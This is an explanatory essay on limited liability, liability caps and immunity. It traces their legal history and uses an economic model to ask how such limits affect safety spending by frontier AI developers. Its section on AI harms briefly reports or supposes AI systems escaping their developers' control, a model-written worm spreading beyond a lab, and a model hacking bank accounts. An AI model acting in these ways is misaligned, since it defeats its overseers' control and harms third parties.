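# Limited liability for high-risk ventures, and whether it should extend to frontier AI developers

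## What is limited liability, and how does it differ from a liability cap?

Limited liability is the rule that a company's owners can lose what they invested in it but do not owe its debts. Suppose someone buys $10,000 of shares in a chemical company that later fails, owing a billion dollars more than it has. The shares become worthless, but the company's creditors (everyone to whom it owes money) cannot claim the shareholder's house or savings. A liability cap instead protects the company itself, through a statutory limit on what it must pay for a given accident or kind of harm.

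Carney's (1998) survey of the legal and economic literature, *Limited Liability*, reports that virtually all countries have some version of the owners' rule. It was the general rule in the United States after 1830, and the British Parliament granted limited liability to members of registered companies in 1855 and 1856. The Delaware Code's *General Corporation Law*, which governs many of the largest American companies, provides that stockholders are not personally liable for the corporation's debts unless its founding document says otherwise. The West Virginia Code's *Liability of shareholders* refers to the corporation's "acts or debts", so the protection clearly covers harm the company does as well as money it borrows.

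The one exception under both statutes is that shareholders remain liable for their own conduct. An engineer who owns shares and carelessly switches off a safety system may owe damages for doing so, but not for owning the shares. According to an article in Business Law Today, the purpose of the corporation is to remove the liability that comes from merely being an owner "and to do nothing else". In an ordinary partnership, by contrast, the common law lets a creditor collect the firm's entire debt from any one partner, most likely the richest.

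When one corporation owns another, limited liability protects the parent company from its subsidiary's debts just as it protects an individual shareholder. Carney notes that a number of scholars accept the rule for individual investors but object to it for parent companies, because a large company can use subsidiaries to keep its main assets out of reach of the people its riskiest activities might hurt.

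### Strangers, lenders and the law of tort

Tort is the body of law that lets people sue for compensation when someone has wrongfully harmed them. In the United States, judges have made most of it, state by state, and legislatures can change it by statute. *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance* (van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung, 2024) explains that everyone has a general duty, independent of any contract, to take reasonable care not to injure other people or damage their property. A company owes this duty to everyone its activities foreseeably put at risk.

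A third party is someone harmed by a business they have no contract with. If an AI system disables a power grid, the households that lose power are third parties to the company that built the system. The company's paying customer is not a third party, and the company can sometimes use their contract to reduce what it owes that customer. It can't do this with the households because it has no contract with them.

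What the households must prove depends on the standard of liability. Under negligence, the company pays only if it failed to take reasonable care and this failure caused the harm. To judge whether it took reasonable care, courts look at expert opinion, whether the company broke a safety statute, and whether it fell short of industry practice. Under strict liability, the company pays for harm it caused even if it took every reasonable precaution. Courts apply strict liability to a few abnormally dangerous activities, such as keeping wild animals or storing explosives in a populated area, and van der Merwe and colleagues describe courts as quite hesitant to add to the list. The law on defective products mixes the two standards in proportions that vary from state to state. A company that owes damages under any of these rules may still be unable to pay them.

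Once a court awards damages against a company, the victim becomes an involuntary creditor, someone the company owes money because it harmed them. A voluntary creditor, such as a bank, can read the accounts, charge a riskier borrower more interest, demand collateral or refuse the loan. The victim never had the chance to do any of this. Carney finds general agreement that lenders charge companies for the risk that limited liability puts on them, so that the company bears the cost in the end, but he finds no such agreement about tort victims.

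The line between voluntary and involuntary creditors is a little blurry. Some authors count small suppliers as involuntary because investigating each customer's finances would cost them more than it is worth. Carney replies that suppliers can see each month whether their bills are paid, and can spread their risk over many customers. A household harmed by a blackout can't protect itself in either of these ways.

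### Four limits and one accident

In public debate, people tend to use "limited liability" for anything that stops victims from collecting in full. Scholars do too. Carney's survey, for example, treats the corporate form, statutory caps and bankruptcy as ways of achieving it. These work quite differently, which is easiest to see by applying each to the same accident.

Take a company with $50 billion in assets, no other debts and no insurance. Its shareholders have far more than that in other investments. An accident costs strangers $500 billion, and the courts hold the company liable for the whole amount.

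Even with no legal limit of any kind, the company cannot pay more than $50 billion, because that is all it has. Lawyers call a company judgment-proof when it cannot pay the full damages it owes, and the part it cannot pay does not deter it. This practical limit applies under both negligence and strict liability. Without limited liability, though, the victims could seek the remaining $450 billion from the shareholders, who have the money.

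With limited liability for owners, the company still owes $500 billion and pays $50 billion, but nobody else is liable for the remaining $450 billion. The shareholders lose the company and keep everything else they own. A court can occasionally set the rule aside and make owners pay a company's debts, which lawyers call piercing the veil, but Carney reports that this is virtually unknown for large companies with publicly traded shares.

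A liability cap limits what the company itself owes. Suppose a statute caps the company's liability for this kind of accident at $10 billion. The company pays that and carries on in business with $40 billion, which still belongs to its shareholders. The victims lose their claim to the other $490 billion, even though the company could have paid $40 billion of it. A $100 billion cap would change nothing in this case, because the company would run out of money first. Carney's examples of such caps include the Price-Anderson Act for American nuclear power and the Warsaw Convention for airline passengers.

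Immunity goes further and bars the claim altogether. It often comes with conditions, in which case people also call it a safe harbour. A legislature might provide, for example, that nobody can sue an AI developer that followed the safety regulations. Van der Merwe and colleagues accept that legislatures are entitled to make this choice but urge caution, because regulation also has gaps. A company that meets the conditions pays nothing, however much money it has. If it fails to meet them, ordinary liability applies, and the company may not have enough money to pay the claim.

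| Rules in force | Company pays | Shareholders pay from their other wealth | Victims go without | Left in the company |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No legal limit, only an empty treasury | $50 billion | $450 billion, if victims can collect it | $0 | $0 |
| Limited liability for owners | $50 billion | $0 | $450 billion | $0 |
| Limited liability plus a $10 billion cap | $10 billion | $0 | $490 billion | $40 billion |
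| Limited liability plus immunity | $0 | $0 | $500 billion | $50 billion |

"Go without" here means receiving no payment from the company or its owners. Victims' own insurers, or taxpayers, might cover some of the shortfall. The first row is optimistic, because collecting from many thousands of scattered shareholders is slow and expensive, and some would never pay.

Most of the victims' loss in this example comes from the rule that shareholders already have. Limited liability takes $450 billion from them, the cap another $40 billion, and immunity the last $10 billion. With a smaller accident the order reverses. If the harm is $30 billion, the company can pay all of it, and limited liability costs the victims nothing. The $10 billion cap leaves them $20 billion short, and immunity leaves them with nothing. So limited liability matters only when the harm is larger than the company, whereas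 a cap starts to matter at the first dollar above the ceiling. (Each of these limits can also change how much the company spends on preventing the accident, which the table takes as given.)

The $50 billion is also roughly the best case for victims. Under American law, lenders with collateral are paid before tort victims, so if banks had lent the company $20 billion against its data centres, the victims would share the remaining $30 billion. Lenders without collateral would share with the victims in proportion to what each is owed. If the company instead owed $30 billion to such lenders, claims would total $530 billion, and the victims would get 500/530 of the assets, or about $47 billion. A company can also keep most of its assets out of a court's reach. Carney describes several methods: pledging assets to a friendly creditor, putting the dangerous activity into a thinly funded subsidiary,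 or moving valuable property into a separate entity that the risky company's bankruptcy does not affect. A high share price doesn't guarantee much either, because it reflects the profits that investors expect, and a disaster on this scale would probably destroy many of those.

Courts sometimes limit liability without a statute. Van der Merwe and colleagues point out that judges have limited companies' liability for very large harms on the ground that "enormous" or "indeterminate" liability is unfair, and that some have shielded gun manufacturers from suits over foreseeable misuse of their products. These decisions are harder to predict than a cap, because a company learns whether it is protected only after the accident and the lawsuit.

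### Frontier AI developers and the harm they might cause

A frontier AI developer is a company that trains the most capable general-purpose AI models. Statutes usually define the term more precisely by computing power or money. California's SB 53, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), covers anyone who has trained, or begun to train, a broadly capable model with more than 10^26 computing operations. It puts heavier duties on developers whose revenue, with affiliates, exceeded $500 million in the previous year. According to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026), the framework proposed by Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, would cover developers of very large models if their yearly earnings from AI exceed $500 million or their yearly AI research spending exceeds $1 billion. SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as one of contributing,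 in a single incident, to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries or more than $1 billion in property damage. The incident must involve a model that gives expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, that carries out a cyberattack or a serious crime such as murder or theft without meaningful human oversight, or that evades the control of its developer or user. Anthropic's draft federal bill, as described in CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*, has the same two thresholds and a similar list of incidents, involving a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model outside its developer's control. Van der Merwe and colleagues give more concrete examples, including a computer worm that a model writes during a laboratory test and that escapes to millions of machines, and a model that hacks into bank accounts after a user tells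 it to make money. Nothing this large appears to have happened yet. Agents have already escaped their developers' control, but Baker Botts found no damage above $1 billion and no widespread deaths as of November 2026, based on incident reports that leading laboratories had recently disclosed. The $500 billion accident is therefore hypothetical, and its damage would be 500 times California's threshold for property damage.

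How existing tort law would treat such cases is uncertain, since courts have decided few if any about general-purpose models. In Congress, Representative Lori Trahan's draft CLAIM Act would help third parties sue AI developers (Wu, 2026, *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*), and a Senate bill has a similar aim (Crowell & Moring, 2026, *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress*). These remain proposals, and at the start of December 2026 a business leaders' group was still calling for AI liability rules (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*).

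The shareholders of frontier AI developers have limited liability under ordinary company law. A legislature could decide separately whether they should keep it when an AI system does more damage than the company can pay for, and whether the company itself should also get a cap or an immunity. The two decisions affect different money. In the $500 billion accident, the shareholders' limited liability determines who bears the $450 billion that the company does not have, while a cap or an immunity determines whether the company must pay the $50 billion that it does have.

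## Why does it take a statute to limit what owners owe to strangers?

In the $500 billion accident, limited liability spares the shareholders the $450 billion that the company cannot pay. Without company law, they could get some of this protection by bargaining with the company's lenders, but they could not get it from the households. Hansmann and Kraakman (2000) explain why in *The Essential Role of Organizational Law*, where they consider which of a company's main features its founders could create by contract alone.

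### What a contract can do

Without company law, the law of agency would decide what the owners owe. Agency law makes a principal, the person on whose behalf an agent acts, liable for what the agent does in the course of the job. Hansmann and Kraakman argue that owners who keep minimal control over the managers would count as principals, so each owner would owe all of the firm's debts, as a partner does (joint and several liability). An owner who paid the whole sum would then have to recover the others' portions from them. A retired teacher with ten shares would in principle owe the same $450 billion as the company's billionaire founder.

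Owners can escape this rule by getting creditors to waive it. Hansmann and Kraakman imagine a world in which the ordinary partnership is the only kind of firm. The partnership would put a clause in each of its contracts limiting the creditor to the firm's assets and excluding the partners' personal wealth. The clause is easy to draft, but getting everyone to accept it is harder, because small suppliers often use their own standard invoices, which don't contain it. The only obstacle is the expense, which a firm that cared enough could pay.

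For lenders and suppliers, then, company law mostly saves paperwork. *Are Corporations Creatures of the State?* (Hessen, 2011), a chapter from the late 1970s put online in 2011, quotes the legal scholar Adolf Berle's view that an incorporation statute in effect adds an implied waiver to every contract a corporation makes. A creditor who dislikes the waiver can refuse it. In an encyclopedia entry on corporations, Hessen points out that lenders may demand a personal guarantee from a shareholder, which makes limited liability somewhat illusory for a new and untested business.

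But a waiver binds only the person who gives it, and the household in the blackout never gave one. The company can't realistically collect waivers in advance, because it doesn't know whom it will harm. It would need one from everyone it might harm, which for a widely used AI model could mean most of the country, and it would have to keep collecting them as people come of age or arrive from abroad. Anyone could refuse or demand payment for signing, and each person who refused would keep a full claim against every shareholder. After the accident the company knows who the victims are, but by then they hold a claim worth money and have no reason to give it up for nothing.

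Hansmann and Kraakman regard it as true almost by definition that only a statute can limit what owners owe to tort victims. Their main thesis is that limited liability is of "distinctly secondary importance", and that the essential job of company law is to protect the *company's* assets from its owners' personal creditors. (To get that protection by contract, every owner would need the agreement of everyone he or she personally owes money to.) They make an exception for tort victims because no contract could limit liability to them, though they doubt that the statute should.

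### Insurance, indemnities and terms of service

Companies use contracts to manage the risk of harming strangers. These contracts allocate the loss among the parties who sign them, but they leave the victim's claim intact.

Liability insurance is the most common. An insurer promises to pay claims against the company up to some maximum. If the company in the example had a $20 billion policy, the victims would collect $70 billion instead of $50 billion, and without limited liability the shareholders would still owe the other $430 billion. They could buy more insurance, if anyone would sell it, but the policy's maximum limits only what the insurer owes, not what the company or its owners owe.

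An indemnity is a promise to reimburse someone for a loss. An AI developer might make a power company promise to cover any claims that arise from its use of the developer's model. The households could still sue the developer, which would have to pay them and then recover the money from the power company. If the power company were bankrupt, the developer would bear the loss. Shareholders could make similar promises to one another, so that someone with 1% of the shares ends up paying 1% of the damages. But the victims could still demand the full amount from any one shareholder, so these promises would protect the retired teacher only if the other shareholders had the money to keep them.

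Terms of service can limit a customer's claims against the developer, but not anyone else's. Someone who clicks "I agree" may give up the right to sue, or accept that the developer owes no more than the year's subscription fees, though courts do not always enforce such terms. If that customer's use of the model blacks out a city, the developer may still owe the city a great deal, even if it owes the customer very little.

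### The English experiment before 1855

English businesses operated for decades in something close to the world that Hansmann and Kraakman imagine. Before 1844, manufacturing firms could not generally become corporations, so the large ones formed joint-stock companies. These companies had tradable shares, but in law they were roughly partnerships, and every shareholder was liable for everything the company owed. In May 1824, according to Hansard, the record of parliamentary debates, a member of the House of Commons asked what security the public had when it dealt with certain new companies. The minister William Huskisson replied that anyone who won a judgment against a company's treasurer and was not paid could choose any one or more of its members and collect the full amount from them.

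This did not stop people from investing. By 1844 there were nearly a thousand joint-stock companies in England, according to Hansmann and Kraakman, and some had thousands of shareholders. Companies tried to protect their shareholders by putting "Limited" after their names, printing notices of limited liability on their stationery, and writing clauses into their contracts. Others used a trust. Kempin, in *Limited Liability in Historical Perspective*, describes how trustees held the business's property for the investors under a deed with a clause freeing the investors from the business's debts. The Court of Chancery enforced such a clause if the creditor knew about it when extending credit.

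The courts eventually upheld the clauses in joint-stock companies' contracts too. The leading case is *Hallett v. Dowdall* (1852), which involved an insurance company. The Supreme Court of Pennsylvania, discussing the case in 1865, stressed that the limit appeared on the face of the policy and that the insurer and the policyholder had expressly agreed to it. Two years after *Hallett*, in the *Sea, Fire & Life* case, an English court considered a company that had put its limit only in its deed of association, the agreement among its shareholders. Hansmann and Kraakman report that this clause did not bind creditors, even if they had express notice of it.

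The two cases distinguish knowing about a limit from agreeing to it. A policyholder who signs a policy containing the limit has agreed to it, but a creditor who has merely heard of the shareholders' private arrangement has not. Under the Chancery rule for trusts, however, a creditor's knowledge was enough. None of these cases involved an accident victim, so they support the argument about strangers only indirectly, but the inference is fairly safe. If a company could not bind a creditor who had read its deed and dealt with it anyway, it could hardly bind a pedestrian who had never heard of the deed. Even under the Chancery rule, the creditor, unlike the pedestrian, had a chance to learn of the limit and walk away.

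Kempin, in discussing *Myers v. Irwin* (1816), explains that some Pennsylvania banking associations tried to limit their liability by announcing the limit to the world at large. The legislature passed an act in 1808 to counter this. In 1865 the state's Supreme Court also thought it contrary to public policy for individuals to give themselves "a personal irresponsibility" that belonged to corporations created under the state's laws.

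Incorporation did not always limit owners' liability, either. From 1844 English manufacturing firms could incorporate, but until 1855 their shareholders remained liable for the firm's debts. The *Joint Stock Banks Act 1844*, as reproduced in the Irish Statute Book, explicitly kept a bank's shareholders liable "as fully as if the said Company were not incorporated". Parliament evidently thought it could make a company a legal person separate from its owners and still hold the owners liable, contrary to the claim sometimes made that limited liability simply follows from that separation.

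### Would a passive investor owe anything in the first place?

The argument so far assumes that the law would make shareholders pay if no statute protected them. Hessen denies that it should. He argues that corporations are created by private agreement rather than granted by the state. Accident victims are an obvious problem for this view, and he concedes that limited liability toward them is not contractual. But he argues that ordinary investors were never the right people to sue, so a rule that protects them is not a privilege.

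Hessen argues that liability for someone else's carelessness should follow control. English courts decided centuries ago that a master must answer for a servant who, say, injures a pedestrian while driving the master's carriage. The rule let the victim sue someone who could pay, and it gave the master a reason to choose and supervise his servants carefully, which he could do because he hired and instructed them himself. Courts later applied the rule to business partners, who also pick and monitor their employees. A shareholder who merely supplies money does none of this. Hessen therefore thinks a corporation's officers should be liable for its employees' torts whether or not they own any shares, and passive investors should owe nothing.

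His position is less friendly to business owners than it sounds. An entrepreneur who runs and wholly owns a company would be liable under his rule, and he calls it an injustice that such people can now use a thinly funded corporation to avoid liability. In a company with a powerful founder and many small shareholders, the founder could owe the whole $450 billion, leaving the teacher with no liability.

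Hansmann and Kraakman think a minimal degree of control is enough to make someone a principal, and even small shareholders usually get to vote for directors. Hessen would require an active part in managing the business or in choosing and supervising its employees. If that rule were the common law (the law judges make when there is no statute), the teacher would need no statute to avoid liability, and Hansmann and Kraakman's argument would apply only to owners with real influence.

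The historical record mostly favours Hansmann and Kraakman. When Huskisson said that a claimant could choose any member of the company, he made no exception for passive ones. In an 1865 case (reproduced on BAILII), the House of Lords held that trustees who had bought shares with trust money were personally liable to the company's creditors. These trustees were about as passive as shareholders can be, since they held the shares for someone else's benefit. The Lord Chancellor objected that their argument would create two classes of partner, one with limited liability and one without, and that the directors had no power to agree to this.

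The history of the limited partnership also suggests that limiting owners' liability takes a statute. In a limited partnership, passive partners risk only what they put in, while the managing partners remain fully liable. This is close to what Hessen says the law should provide for everyone. Yet Carney finds that common-law countries did not generally recognise the arrangement. New York had to adopt it by statute in 1822, and England did so only in 1907. Those statutes would have been largely pointless if passive investors had already been protected.

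Hessen seems to be proposing a rule rather than describing one that courts applied. A defender might object that this evidence is mainly about unpaid debts, whereas his argument is about accidents. But Hessen complains that American judges treat both kinds of liability identically, and he accepts that a partner is liable to tort victims for everything he or she owns.

Modern law does not consistently follow Hessen's principle either. *Unpacking Limited Liability* (Thompson, 1994) identifies two main exceptions to the protection that corporate law gives individuals. Some statutes make managers personally liable for certain violations by their firms, whether or not they own shares, which fits the principle. But when courts pierce the corporate veil, they hold shareholders liable, and Thompson infers that courts are concerned with people who stand to profit, even if they lack control.

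Hessen ends by saying that the dispute is irrelevant to giant corporations, because they have enough insurance or assets to pay. That is true of a vehicle accident, but not of the $500 billion accident or of smaller disasters at smaller companies. Hansmann and Kraakman had such cases in mind when they wrote of potentially massive liability for environmental damage, workplace hazards and harmful products.

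### Legal limits that did not come from a general statute

Another objection to the idea that owners need a statute is that other sources of law have sometimes protected them. In Britain the Crown could limit owners' liability through a charter. Under the *Chartered Companies Act, 1837*, also in the Irish Statute Book, the Crown could use a formal grant called letters patent to restrict what each member owed per share. This protection still came from the state under a statute, but each company had to ask for it individually.

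American judges sometimes read limited liability into a charter that did not mention it. Kempin describes an 1809 Massachusetts case about a turnpike corporation that could take private land for its road but had to compensate the owners. One claimant won a judgment against the corporation and tried to make its members pay, arguing that they were like the inhabitants of New England towns, who were personally liable for road assessments. The court rejected the analogy and held only the corporation liable. Kempin cautiously reads the case as support for the idea that a corporation's members are liable only if the legislature expressly says so.

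Landowners whose property a company takes are involuntary creditors, or close to it, yet in this case their claim against the members failed without any general statute on limited liability. The legislature had created the corporation, though, and the court relied on the wording of its charter. The case shows that the default can change once the state has incorporated a business. Partners are liable by default, but members of a Massachusetts corporation may not have been. The legislature soon made them liable through a general act imposing unlimited liability, which Carney reports it did not repeal until 1830.

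Maritime law is a stronger counterexample. In *The Sea Corporation*, Anderson (2023) argues that the law of merchant ships developed nearly all the features of the modern corporation, including limited liability, mostly without legislation. Investors held transferable shares in a ship. If the ship incurred a debt or injured someone, they could limit what they owed to the ship's value, even if damage or sinking had reduced it. Anderson cites the standard view that almost all ship-owning countries had some form of this rule before the United States enacted it by statute in 1851. *Limitation of Liability*, an article in the Tulane Law Review, quotes the judge Oliver Wendell Holmes, who wrote that by the Middle Ages the ship was "not only the source, but the limit of liability".

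The limit worked through the maritime lien, a right over the ship itself. Suppose a merchant ship runs down a fishing boat through its captain's carelessness. The fisherman has a claim against the ship, even if someone who had only hired it was in charge. The ship is also all he can count on, since the law lets the owners limit their liability to it. The rule binds him without his agreement because it is part of the law of property at sea, much as a stranger has to respect a farm's boundaries without having signed anything.

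To limit what they owe to strangers, owners need a rule of law that applies to people who never agreed to it. Judges can in principle make such a rule, so a statute is not strictly necessary. The maritime limit is consistent with Hansmann and Kraakman's claim about contracts, because it did not rest on a contract with the victim. Under that limit, owners stayed liable for their own fault and for contracts they made themselves. Maritime law also lets the ship's tort victims collect before its contract creditors, a priority that ordinary company law does not give tort victims.

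It is less clear how firmly American judges had established the maritime limit before 1851. Anderson's best example is *The Rebecca* (1831), in which Judge Ware, a federal trial judge in Maine, worked out how the lien and the limit fit together. He also gave an economic reason for them, which was to encourage "dormant capital". But other courts hardly cited the decision until the 1880s, so investors who wanted to be sure of the limit had good reason to prefer an act of Congress.

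### New York's statute for privateers

New York had already used company law to attract money into a dangerous maritime business. During the War of 1812 against Britain, the United States had a tiny navy and relied heavily on privateers, private warships with government permission to capture enemy merchant vessels. Bainbridge's *The Law and Economics of An Act to Encourage Privateering Associations* examines a New York law of 1814 that allowed investors in privateers to form corporations. They filed a certificate with the secretary of state instead of asking the legislature for their own charter, and got a company with a board of directors, transferable shares and limited liability.

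Fitting out a privateer cost about $40,000, because a merchant ship needed faster rigging, stronger decks for the guns and room for a large crew. The crew usually took half the net profit, and the owners shared the rest. Treasury Secretary Albert Gallatin compared the business to a lottery. An estimated 73% of the privateers commissioned in 1812 failed to earn a profit, but the *Chasseur* of Baltimore took 14 ships and earned its owners an estimated $221,000. In a second article, *How the Business of Privateering Contributed to the Evolution of Corporate Law*, on the CLS Blue Sky Blog, Bainbridge argues that limited liability let people of moderate means invest in privateers, since they could not afford to risk everything they had on a ship.

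The protection was weaker than a modern shareholder's. The Act made members individually responsible for the company's debts at its dissolution "to the extent of their respective shares of stock", and no further. Courts read similar words in an earlier New York statute as double liability, under which shareholders could lose their investment and then owe the same amount again. On that reading, someone with $4,000 of stock, a tenth of a typical privateer, could lose $8,000, while a partner in the same venture could lose everything they owned.

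Privateers could also harm strangers by seizing a neutral country's ship by mistake or robbing its crew. They had to post bonds and bring the ships they captured before a court, which decided whether the capture was lawful. In *Del Col v. Arnold* (1796), the Supreme Court held the owners of a privateer responsible for the conduct of its officers and crew, up to the full value of the property injured or destroyed. *The Amiable Nancy* (1818) arose from the plunder of a neutral schooner during the War of 1812. The Court accepted that the owners had not ordered or joined in the crew's conduct, but it still made them pay for the actual losses and spared them only punitive damages.

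These decisions pose a problem for both objections above. Hessen would hold the owners responsible because they chose the captain, but they were ashore and could not supervise him, and the Court regarded them as innocent. In *Del Col*, the owners' liability was based on the victim's loss rather than the privateer's value, so the maritime limit that Anderson describes did not help them.

Whether the 1814 Act would have helped them depends on what "debts" meant. If a court had awarded damages against the company before it dissolved, the award was plausibly a debt like any other. A claim still in dispute is harder to call a debt, since nobody yet knew whether the company owed anything. Parliament's 1837 Act on chartered companies used broader words, "debts, contracts, engagements, and liabilities", and West Virginia's modern statute refers to a corporation's "acts or debts". The New York legislature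 may have used the narrower word without thinking about wrongful captures.

The narrower meaning of "debts" could have been better for shareholders. The clause made them liable for the company's debts, but only up to the value of their stock. If damages for a wrongful capture were not "debts", the clause would not apply and a court would need some other rule. Under the approach of the Massachusetts turnpike case, shareholders would have owed the neutral shipowner nothing beyond their original investment, which was less than they owed the company's sailmaker. Under the partnership rule, they would have been liable for all the damages. Suppose the company had no assets left and owed $100,000 for a wrongful capture. If the damages were "debts", the investor with $4,000 of stock would owe a further $4,000. If they were not, the investor would owe nothing more under the turnpike approach, or up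 to $100,000 under the partnership rule.

Apparently no court ever had to decide, because Bainbridge found no evidence that anyone formed a company under the Act. He suggests several reasons. The law came late in the war, when the British blockade had tightened. Merchants already knew how to run privateers as partnerships, and the legal and reputational risks of the trade may have put people off. The Act is therefore good evidence of what legislators thought would attract investors, but not of whether limited liability did attract them.

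### The manufacturing statute of 1811 and the English Act of 1855

New York's privateering law followed its manufacturing law of 1811, widely regarded as the first American statute that let businesses incorporate without a special act of the legislature. The 1811 law covered only certain industries, including textiles, glass, metal and paint. Americans had mostly imported these goods from England, and trade disputes had interrupted the supply. Bainbridge concludes that the legislature offered incorporation to encourage domestic production. In 1822, a New York court said that one of the only advantages a company under the 1811 Act had over a partnership was that its shareholders were not liable for more than they had subscribed.

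Parliament took longer to allow limited liability. Carney reports that the main argument for it in the 1850s was that the 1844 Act, which let companies incorporate without it, had failed to draw investors into new businesses. Wealthy people were especially reluctant, which makes sense if creditors could choose which shareholders to collect from. Some philanthropists also wanted a safe place for working people's savings. By 1855 some English firms were registering under French or American law instead. Opponents predicted speculation, fraud and difficulty getting credit. In Carney's summary of the debate, both sides were concerned with investors and lenders, and accident victims do not appear.

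Legislators limited owners' liability to solve a problem about credit, but they often worded the statutes broadly enough to cover accidents too. For a long time this made little practical difference. Hansmann and Kraakman call limited liability in tort a historical accident, and suggest that it took hold partly because damages large enough to bankrupt a corporation were rare in the nineteenth and early twentieth centuries.

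The safeguards in the 1855 Act fit the same explanation. A company had to put "Limited" in its name and file information with the registrar to warn potential lenders. Companies had invented this practice themselves decades earlier, but now the limit held whether or not the creditor had agreed to it. The warning was useless to a pedestrian injured by the company, though two other rules could help a little. The Act required a minimum amount of capital, and shareholders who had not paid for their shares in full still owed the rest. Someone who had paid £5 on a £20 share could lose another £15 if the company failed. Carney notes that industrial companies commonly issued shares with large unpaid amounts until the 1890s, which gave their creditors, including anyone they had injured, more to collect.

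## How does a limit on liability change the care a company takes?

A company decides how much to spend on safety before it knows whether there will be an accident. In the $500 billion accident, the company could never pay $450 billion of the damages, so that part gives it no reason to spend more. *The Judgment Proof Problem* (Shavell, 1986) presents a mathematical model of what such a company will do, and later studies start from that model.

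### Shavell's model

Suppose a company is about to begin a risky project, such as releasing a new AI model, and spends x on precautions. The probability of an accident, p(x), falls as x rises, but each extra dollar helps less than the one before. An accident would do harm H. The average cost to everyone, counting both the precautions and the harm that they fail to prevent, is

x + p(x)·H

The best level of precaution makes this sum as small as possible. Now suppose the company is strictly liable, so that it owes damages however careful it was. If L is the most that a court can make it pay, the company's own average cost is

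x + p(x)·min(H, L)

where min(H, L) is the smaller of the harm and the limit. The limit could be a statutory cap or simply the company's lack of assets, and the formula treats both alike. If L is at least as large as H, the two sums are the same, and a company looking after its own interests will choose the best level of precaution for everyone. If L is smaller, the company ignores part of the harm and spends too little.

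Suppose an accident would cause $500 billion of harm (H = 500) and its probability is p(x) = 0.02·e^(−x), where x is spending on precautions in billions of dollars. Without precautions the chance of an accident is 2%, and every $0.7 billion of spending roughly halves it. The average harm starts at $10 billion (2% of $500 billion). The first $0.7 billion of precautions reduces it by about $5 billion, the next by $2.5 billion and the next by $1.25 billion. A fourth $0.7 billion would prevent only about $0.6 billion of harm, which is less than it costs. Spending is optimal when one more dollar of precaution prevents exactly one dollar of average harm, or 10·e^(−x) = 1, which gives x ≈ 2.3 and an accident probability of 0.2%.

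If a company can lose at most $50 billion instead of $500 billion, its average loss without precautions is 2% of $50 billion, or $1 billion. Spending the first $0.7 billion on precautions would reduce that loss by only $0.5 billion, and smaller amounts would also cost more than they save. The company therefore spends nothing on precautions, and the chance of an accident stays at 2%.

| Most the company can lose | Spending on safety | Chance of an accident | Average cost to the company | Average cost to everyone |
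|---|---|---|---|---|
| $50 billion | $0 | 2% | $1.0 billion | $10.0 billion |
| $100 billion | $0.7 billion | 1% | $1.7 billion | $5.7 billion |
| $200 billion | $1.4 billion | 0.5% | $2.4 billion | $3.9 billion |
| $500 billion | $2.3 billion | 0.2% | $3.3 billion | $3.3 billion |

The numbers are invented, and the neat pattern in which doubling the stakes halves the risk comes from the formula I chose for p(x).

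Shavell's general result is that under strict liability, a company takes no care if its assets are below a certain level, and above that level it takes more care the more assets it has.

Shavell assumes that precautions take effort rather than money. If they cost money, safety is slightly cheaper for a company that an accident would bankrupt, because it would have lost that money in the accident anyway. *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance* (Shavell, 2005) notes that this could in theory lead to too much care, but that it matters little when accidents are unlikely. In the example, the $50 billion company would spend about $20 million on precautions instead of nothing.

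Future profits make a bigger difference. If an accident would also end a business expected to earn another $100 billion, the owners of the $50 billion company would lose $150 billion, even though victims could collect only $50 billion. The owners would spend about $1.1 billion on safety, which would reduce the chance of an accident to about 0.7%. A cap on liability can weaken this incentive too, because a company that pays the capped amount may survive and keep earning.

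Limited liability can eliminate a company's incentive to take precautions that make an accident less harmful rather than less likely. Suppose a company with $50 billion in assets could install a shutdown system that would reduce an accident's harm from $500 billion to $300 billion. The company would lose all its assets either way, so the system is worth nothing to it. In *Minimum Asset and Liability Insurance Requirements on Judgment-Proof Individuals*, Kim and Koh (2019) reworked Shavell's model for precautions of this kind and found that completely banning judgment-proof people from the activity could be best.

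The model also assumes that the company can foresee the accident. Carney cites Schwartz's (1985) argument that the harms behind mass lawsuits are often unforeseeable, and that liability cannot deter them without discouraging too much other activity. If so, raising L would do little to improve safety. The argument is less convincing for the AI accidents that California's SB 53 already lists, because developers can hardly claim those were unforeseeable.

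### Caps and compulsory insurance

A company takes less care if its liability is capped below the value of its assets. For a company with $200 billion in assets, a $100 billion cap would halve safety spending and double the chance of an accident, from 0.5% to 1%. A $50 billion cap would end safety spending, while a $300 billion cap would have no effect.

A company can take more care under a cap above its assets if the law also makes it insure up to the cap. Suppose the company with $50 billion faces a cap of $200 billion and must insure the $150 billion it could not pay itself. If the insurer can check the company's precautions, it will charge about $3 billion when there are none and about $0.75 billion when the chance of an accident is down to 0.5%. Because precautions lower its premium, the company spends $1.4 billion on them, as it would if it had $200 billion of its own.

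The insurance, not the cap, produces this improvement. Requiring the company to insure against the full $500 billion would raise spending to $2.3 billion, if an insurer were willing to sell the policy. The cap reduces the amount of insurance the company has to find.

The law has to require the insurance because a judgment-proof company has little reason to buy it. Shavell gives the example of someone with $30,000 who might owe $100,000. If he bought full cover, 70% of the premium would go toward losses he could otherwise avoid paying for. For a company with $50 billion facing a $500 billion accident, the share is 90%. A company that cares only about its average profit would buy no cover.

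Compulsory insurance can backfire if insurers can't observe precautions. Suppose the company with $200 billion must buy cover for the whole $500 billion. Its premium doesn't depend on how careful it is, and the insurer pays for any accident, so it stops spending on safety and the chance of an accident rises from 0.5% to 2%. Shavell thinks insurers can check physical equipment more easily than behaviour, and gives the example of an electric utility that might skimp on training the operators of its nuclear plant. An AI developer's insurer might be able to confirm that the developer had run a safety test, but find it harder to tell how seriously the staff took the results.

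An insurance requirement reduces safety spending much less if the company's own assets count towards it. The company with $200 billion would then insure only the remaining $300 billion or so. An accident would still bankrupt it, so it would still spend almost $1.4 billion on safety. It would have slightly less to lose only because it had paid the premium. Shavell found that most of the insurance statutes he examined work essentially this way.

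### Whether to take the risk at all

Liability also affects whether a company begins a project. In the example, even a project with the best precautions costs society $3.3 billion on average, so one that earns $2 billion is not worth doing. The company with $50 billion would do it anyway, because its own average cost is only $1 billion. It would take no precautions, so the average cost to society would be $10 billion, a net loss of $8 billion. A company with $200 billion at stake would face an average cost of $2.4 billion and turn the project down.

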